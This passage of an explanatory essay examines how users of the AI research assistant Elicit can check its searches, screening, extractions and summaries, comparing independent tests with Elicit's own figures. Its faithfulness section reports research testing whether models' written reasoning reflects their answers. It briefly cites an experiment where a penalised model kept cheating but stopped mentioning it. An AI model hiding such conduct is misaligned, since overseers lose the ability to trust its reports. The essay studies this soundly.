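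This is closer to Ought's position in 2019, when it accepted answers from end-to-end systems as long as people could split up the work of judging them. The second model's criticism now does part of that judging, and this criticism comes from training that Elicit may not be able to inspect.

At the end of September 2026, Elicit began turning its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data into skills that its agent can choose to use. Stuhlmüller and Byun had allowed for this, since they thought that splitting a task was itself a subtask that a system could do as it worked. But they proposed supervising that subtask like any other. The accuracy figures for Claude Opus 4.5 cover extraction and reports, and the BioDecisionBench scores cover the finished advice, so neither directly measures whether the agent chose good steps.

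## What a user of Elicit can see and check

Elicit's users cannot look inside the models it uses, so they have to judge a result by what the software shows them. They may see the steps, meaning which searches Elicit ran, which papers it dropped and what it looked for in the rest. They may also see the evidence for a step, such as the sentence in a paper that gives the number of participants. And they may have grounds to believe that the steps shown produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. A system can offer one of these without the others. For example, it can show correct steps that did not produce its answer, like a pupil who copies the answer to a sum and then makes up the working.

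In Ought's experiments with people, readers could see the steps and the evidence. Anyone could read the questions and replies afterwards, and in the movie-review experiment each judge also explained each rating in writing, next to the quotes in the claim tree. These explanations may not have been faithful, because people often can't say accurately why they believe something. But the design limited how much an explanation could differ from the judge's actual reasons, because a judge who had seen only one subclaim and a few quotes could not have based the rating on the rest of the review.

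### What the screen has shown since 2022

In 2022 Elicit's users saw a table with one paper per row. That March, Ought let them sort the papers by date or citations and keep only abstracts that contained a chosen word. A year later Janice Kung, a librarian at the University of Alberta, listed columns for the intervention, outcomes, number of participants and population. Users could check a cell in these columns against a single abstract, which was worth doing given the 10% error rate in 2022.

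Checking became harder once Elicit extracted data from whole papers, where the relevant sentence might be on any page. Elicit therefore shows the passages behind a value and a short explanation. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, a preprint from 2025, call these the "Supporting quotes" and "Reasoning" fields. They ran into a case that shows how a user traces a value back. One of their columns recorded whether an article says what each author contributed. For some articles, the trace would have gone roughly like this:

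1. The user finds "Yes" in the column and opens the cell.
2. The supporting quote is a sentence from the methods section, which says that two authors did the screening.
3. The reasoning is that the article therefore states the authors' contributions.
4. The user goes to that place in the article and finds that the quote is genuine. But the column was meant for a full statement that covers all the work, and the article has none, so the user changes the value to "No".

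The display worked here, but only for someone who knew what the column meant. It helps much less when the value is "not reported", because no quote can show that something is absent. Lagisz and colleagues found that Elicit missed the funding statement in most of the articles they assessed, although such statements are standardised and easy for a person to spot. A user would have to search the article to catch this kind of error.

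A quote is still much better than a page number, because ordinary software can check whether a quoted sentence occurs in a paper, while somebody has to open the page to check a page number. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which a language model, not Elicit, reviewed a table of data where the researchers had planted errors. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them.

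For screening, Elicit shows whether each paper meets each inclusion criterion, with one column per criterion. It combines these judgements into a score, giving more weight to important criteria, and keeps papers above a cut-off. The displayed steps produce the result more clearly here than elsewhere in Elicit, because the score follows from the columns. The score doesn't show how the model judged each criterion, but it does let users check why a paper was dropped. In one test, Elicit dropped an eligible study that scored 4.8 because the cut-off was "greater than 4.8", and the testers could see exactly why.

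Search was the least visible stage. Elicit conceded in 2026 that searching by meaning is less transparent and reproducible than searching by keyword. It now runs both and reports which searches it ran. Its 2026 version also gives a reason and supporting quotes for each screening decision, and links each extracted value to the quotes, tables or figures behind it.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

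A summary of several papers is harder to check than a table cell, because one sentence may rest on three abstracts. Elicit's 2023 paper *Factored Verification* automated the check by splitting it up:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims.
2. For each claim, a model gets the claim and the source text and judges whether the text supports it. With GPT-4, the researchers used the probability that the model gave to the word "Yes".
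3. The program multiplies the probabilities, as OpenAI's step-by-step scorer did for mathematics, and a low product marks the summary as suspect.
4. To repair the summary, the program collects the criticisms of the unsupported claims and asks a model to rewrite the text.

Elicit counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't support it, even if the claim was true. It first tried the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a public test in which some summaries contain a planted error. GPT-4 classified 76.2% correctly, barely more than the 75.5% it reached by reasoning through the whole summary at once. The weaker ChatGPT gained more from the split, classifying 71.2% correctly with a separate request for each claim and 63.3% when it checked all the claims in one request.

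Elicit then took 200 real search queries from its users and had four models summarise the top eight abstracts for each. By hand, the researchers inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on single claims. They agreed with every "supported" but with only 66% of the "unsupported", so they cut the reported numbers of hallucinations by a third:

| Model that wrote the summary | Hallucinations per summary, adjusted | After revision | Summaries with a reported hallucination | After revision |
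|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 0.49 | 54.0% | 41.6% |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 83.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 | 87.0% | 81.5% |

Asking GPT-4 to find and correct its own mistakes in the whole summary raised the number of detected hallucinations by more than a third. The models in the table are long out of date, but the kinds of error are still instructive. In one case, an abstract said that a study investigated whether certain family doctors got shorter waiting times for their patients, but the summary said the study had found that they did.

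The researchers admitted that they would probably have missed many such errors without GPT-4's criticisms. This weakens their finding that GPT-4 was always right when it approved a claim, because in those cases they had no criticism to alert them. The improvement after revision is also uncertain, because the same method supplied the criticisms and did the counting, so a rewritten sentence may have satisfied the checker without being right.

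The paper also reports that when Elicit paid contractors without special knowledge to judge such claims, they agreed on only 38% of the unsupported ones. Showing readers the evidence is therefore not enough if they can't tell whether it supports the claim.

Newer checkers make fewer mistakes in some settings. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which did not involve Elicit, an expert reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. Five were wrong, including a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. Claims on which a second model disagreed with the checker were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. These percentages are based on only five errors,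 but they suggest that it would be useful to show users where two models disagree.

### Searching and screening compared with people

For *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025), Lau and Golder gave Elicit the questions from four finished reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. They did this in February and March 2025. For each question, Elicit chose 500 papers and screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had matched to the original review.

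Elicit's sensitivity, the share of eligible studies that it found and kept, averaged 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. The original reviews averaged 94.5%. The comparison favours the original reviews because the list of eligible studies consisted of those they had found plus 11 that only Elicit had found, so studies that both missed lowered neither figure. But this bias is far too small to explain the gap.

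Elicit missed 125 of the 195 studies in the four reviews. It rejected 34 of them, often because the abstract left something unclear, such as the participants' ages. A person would usually keep a doubtful paper and check the full text. The other 91 were never among the 500, although at least 76 of them were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searched. A user could read the reasons for the 34 rejections and overrule them, but the screen showed nothing about the other 91.

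Lau and Golder also report that Elicit had higher precision (the share of returned papers that are eligible) than the original reviews, at 41.8% against 7.55%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Lau and Golder counted Elicit's papers after it had screened them but the original reviews' papers before screening. Counting all 500 papers per question lowers Elicit's precision to about 6%.

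Elicit published its own evaluation at about the same time, based on 58 published reviews. The software kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and discarded 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. Both tests date from early 2025, so newer software does not explain the difference. Elicit tested only screening, by giving the software papers already known to be relevant, mixed with search results from Consensus, a rival search engine. Lau and Golder's figure also covers the search, but even among the studies that reached the 500, the software kept only 67% in their test. Elicit traced half of its own wrongful rejections to badly worded criteria that the software had written, and expected careful users to fix these. Lau and Golder had already adjusted the criteria when they got the 67% result.

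Other researchers got better results from Elicit when they did the searching themselves. For *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a 2026 review, they collected 500 records, which Elicit and three people then screened separately. Elicit kept 53 records, including all 37 studies that turned out to be eligible, and the people kept 62. A tool that catches 92% of eligible studies would still find all 37 about one time in twenty.

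Elicit published higher figures in 2026, reporting that a single search by meaning finds 95% of the studies in 888 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous medical reviews. Two of Lau and Golder's four reviews came from Cochrane, and Elicit's 500 papers had included 75% of the studies in one and 49% of those in the other. Elicit now collects up to 40,000 papers, and a longer list includes more of the studies. Elicit did not state in its announcement how long the list was when it found the 95%.

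Elicit claims that its abstract screening keeps 97% of relevant papers (sensitivity) and discards 93% of irrelevant ones (specificity). If 50 of 5,000 collected papers were relevant, Elicit would keep about 48 of them along with some 350 irrelevant ones, so only about one in eight of the papers it kept would belong in the review. At its 2025 specificity of 62.8%, it would have kept about 1,800 irrelevant papers. People who write reviews worry more about sensitivity because users can see and remove the extra papers.

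*Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a 2026 review of AI in health economics, finds that language models in general screen with acceptable sensitivity but very uneven specificity, and that results vary more between review topics than between models. An average over many reviews is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will screen for the next one. The review concludes, as do Cochrane and three similar bodies, that a model can serve as a second screener if a person settles the disagreements.

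### Extracting data compared with people

Four independent tests compared the data that Elicit pulled out of papers with data that people had extracted:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | 30 articles, 90 extractions | 92% precision and recall |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 20 trials, 140 values | 50% as complete as the human version or more so, 45.7% incomplete, 4.3% different or wrong |
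| Lagisz and colleagues | 56 articles, 536 values | 82% to 87% correct |
| Hilkenmeier and colleagues | 43 studies, 602 values | 81.4% correct, compared with 86.7% for people |

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) tested Elicit on 30 studies in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*. Elicit described the design of all 30 correctly, but only 23 of its 30 extractions were good enough for the main result that each review was about. Four of the 90 extractions in the test contained made-up or mislabelled data. ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool, did about as well.

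Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*. Elicit gave more detail than the human reviewers on the design of all 20 trials, but its account of the treatment's effects was incomplete for 19 of them. They warn that "more" is not always better and that a shorter answer is not necessarily wrong.

Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, report that the difference between Elicit and people was not statistically significant. A gap of that size would normally be significant with 602 independent values, so they may have adjusted for similarity among values from the same paper. The gap is clearer in Lagisz and colleagues' preprint. Two people independently extracted 208 values and disagreed on 1.9% of them, while Elicit differed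 from the agreed answer on 10.6%. Elicit also exposed eight errors in the human data.

Elicit's own numbers are higher. It reported 94% accuracy in 2025 and 96% in 2026. It also cites a customer, VDI/VDE, that found 99.4%, and a randomised trial in which Elicit made up 1.0% of 5,100 values, about as many as experienced reviewers did. Several differences in what people measured help to explain this:

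- The 96% covers methods, participants and interventions. The independent tests found Elicit weakest on results, which this figure leaves out.
- A hallucination rate counts invented values and not missing ones. Most of the incomplete answers in Bianchi and colleagues' test would not have raised it.
- In 2025 Elicit tested itself on 128 answers to its predefined questions, while several of the independent testers wrote their own. Of 90 questions that Lagisz and colleagues tried, 20 never reached their target of seven right answers out of eight, even after five rounds of rewording. About a third of the remaining questions fell below the target on new articles.
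- A language model did the marking for the 94%. Elicit had found that such marking agrees with a person's 89% of the time, so the marker probably made more errors than the software whose errors it was counting.

Elicit may also be quoting results selectively. Its 2025 evaluation cites researchers at Australia's science agency, CSIRO, who found that Elicit almost never missed information that was there. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the same researchers also reported 27% false positives, but Elicit's post does not mention this.

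The independent tests used versions from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably do better, but an upgrade doesn't always improve a given user's results. In May 2025 Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default for everyone. When Lagisz and colleagues repeated their extractions in this mode, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, possibly because they had tuned their questions to the old version. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

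### Whether the displayed reasoning is the real reasoning

Lagisz and colleagues also ran the same questions on the same files from a second account. About 90% of the values matched, but only 46% of the supporting quotes and 30% of the explanations did. After the change to high-accuracy mode, 77% of the values, 10% of the quotes and none of the explanations matched.

Explanations counted as matching only if their wording was the same, so a mismatch doesn't show that an explanation is false. Two honest people would also word their reasons differently, and a paper may state its sample size in three places, so two explanations could cite different passages. But if a value stays the same while the wording of its explanation changes, the value cannot depend much on that exact wording. The explanation may be a record of how the model reached the value, or the model may have written it to fit the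 value.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether splitting a question brings a model's stated reasoning closer to its real reasoning. They compared three ways of having an early version of Claude answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it wrote and answered subquestions in a single reply. In the third, factored version, it answered each subquestion in a separate request that did not include the original question, then used the answers to choose an option.

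To see whether the model used its written reasoning, they inserted mistakes into it and counted how often the final answer changed. They also put misleading hints into the questions, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell:

| | Step by step | Subquestions in one reply | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
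| Final answer changed after inserted mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints, in points | 11.3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model usually gave the same answer even when its reasoning contained a planted mistake, so the answer often didn't depend on the reasoning the reader saw. When the model answered subquestions separately, its answer followed the written steps much more often. The hints also did little harm because the subquestion requests didn't include them, the same protection that Ought's movie-review judges had. Answering subquestions separately was 4.2 points less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but still more accurate than answering without any reasoning, which scored 79.7%.

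These tests can reveal unfaithful reasoning but can't prove that reasoning is faithful. An answer may depend on both the written steps and something the model never wrote down. When the model combines the subanswers, it sees the original question again and can ignore any that don't fit. The results also come from a 2023 model answering short questions, and reasoning models now write much longer chains of thought. Training can also make a model's written reasoning stop reflecting what it does, as in the OpenAI experiment where a penalised model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

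The faithfulness of the model's stated reasons matters less when users can check the answer directly, as they can for much of Elicit's work. If a quote shows that 120 women took part, the user doesn't need to know how the model found it. Faithfulness matters more where the evidence doesn't settle the answer, for example when Elicit rejects a paper because of "uncertainty" about its population, or when its agent decides which line of evidence to pursue. In these cases the user has to rely mostly on the stated reason, and Elicit does not publish enough about its models for outsiders to test whether it is the model's actual reason.

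### Whether anyone checks

All of this assumes that users check Elicit's output. The evidence on whether they do is indirect, because the independent tests compared that output with human work and did not observe ordinary users. Some published reviews describe thorough checks. For *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a 2026 review about people who inject drugs, one of three reviewers checked every value Elicit extracted. For *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, Elicit ranked 5,000 records in July 2026 and put forward 20, and one author went through all 20. Elicit had no full text for ten, and none of those ten qualified as direct evidence.

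Researchers who describe their checks in a journal article know that other experts will read the description. Someone who wants to know about iron supplements has no expert readers to review their checks, and has less of the knowledge needed to spot a mistake.

Checking also uses up the time that the tool saves. A review of 200 papers with ten columns has 2,000 values, which take almost 17 hours to check at 30 seconds each. Elicit argues that its one-click links make checking quick, and its website quotes a consultant who checked every data point in a review of more than 100 studies within a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than five minutes per study.

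Lagisz, Helms Andersen, Hilkenmeier and their colleagues all recommend a method that relies less on diligence. One person extracts the data without seeing Elicit's answers, Elicit extracts the same data, and someone then looks at the values that differ. In Hilkenmeier and colleagues' test, every value on which Elicit and the human reviewer agreed was correct. The model with the planted errors did badly at a different task, approving an answer already on the screen.

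Elicit replaces only one of the two people who normally extract the data, and the arrangement works only if Elicit and the remaining person make different mistakes. Helms Andersen and colleagues found just one identical error in Elicit's and ChatGPT's 90 extractions, which is encouraging, though a badly worded question could mislead a person and a model in the same way. Most people who use Elicit for a quick answer have not read the papers, so they can check its answer only against the quotes.
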